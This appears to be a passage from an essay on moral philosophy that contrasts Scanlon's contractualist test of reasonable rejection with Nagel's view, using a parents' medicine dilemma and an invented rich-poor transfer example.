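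### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* is one way to judge such bargains. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, assuming everyone was looking for principles that others could accept too. To test a principle, we ask who would have the strongest objection to it, and whether some alternative would avoid giving anyone an equally strong one.

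Contractualism allows partiality. People could reasonably reject a principle that required them to treat every stranger as they treat their own children, because such a principle would leave them unable to be proper parents or friends. But Maria can't object to a principle on the ground that it is bad for *Leo* in particular. She has to appeal to reasons that any parent in her position would have, and David can appeal to these too.

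In the medicine case, David could reject a principle that gave the dose to the stronger parent, since neither parent would have as serious an objection to an even draw. Maria could object that the draw leaves Leo worse off than a struggle would, but that objection rests on her being stronger, and it is hard to see why David should have to accept it. So contractualism can support an even draw where self-interested bargaining would give Leo a 90 per cent chance.

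Nagel doubted that such principles always exist. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), he argued that each person sees things both from an impersonal standpoint, from which everyone matters equally, and from a personal one, from which one's own life and family matter most. On his view, a political arrangement is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably reject it, given both standpoints. He thought there may be no such arrangement when some people are very rich and others very poor. The poor could reasonably reject any scheme that left them much worse off than necessary, and the rich could reasonably reject any scheme that took enough to transform their lives.

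An invented example shows where Scanlon and Nagel differ. Suppose a rich society could transfer *t* units to a poor one, and that the rich society's objection has strength *t* and the poor society's has strength 60 − *t*. If we compare objections, as Scanlon does, the best transfer is 30, since any other would give one side an objection stronger than 30. But suppose, as Nagel allows, that an objection can be strong enough to make rejection reasonable whatever the alternatives are, and that any objection stronger than 20 is. Then the rich can reasonably reject any transfer above 20 and the poor can reasonably reject any transfer below 40, so no transfer is acceptable to both.

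Scanlon's comparative test has the advantage of nearly always giving an answer. It would be strange for the rich to object that a transfer of 30 is too much to ask when any smaller transfer would ask even more of the poor. Nagel's view has the advantage of taking seriously how much people can reasonably be expected to give up. A parent might admit that a principle left everyone with the weakest possible objections and still think she couldn't reasonably be asked to let her child die for it.

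If Nagel is right, future groups could know the whole moral truth, respect every constraint and look in good faith for fair terms, and still find none. A change in their circumstances might make fair terms possible. In the example, if the poor society became less poor, so that its objection fell to 40 − *t*, neither side would have grounds to reject a transfer of exactly 20.
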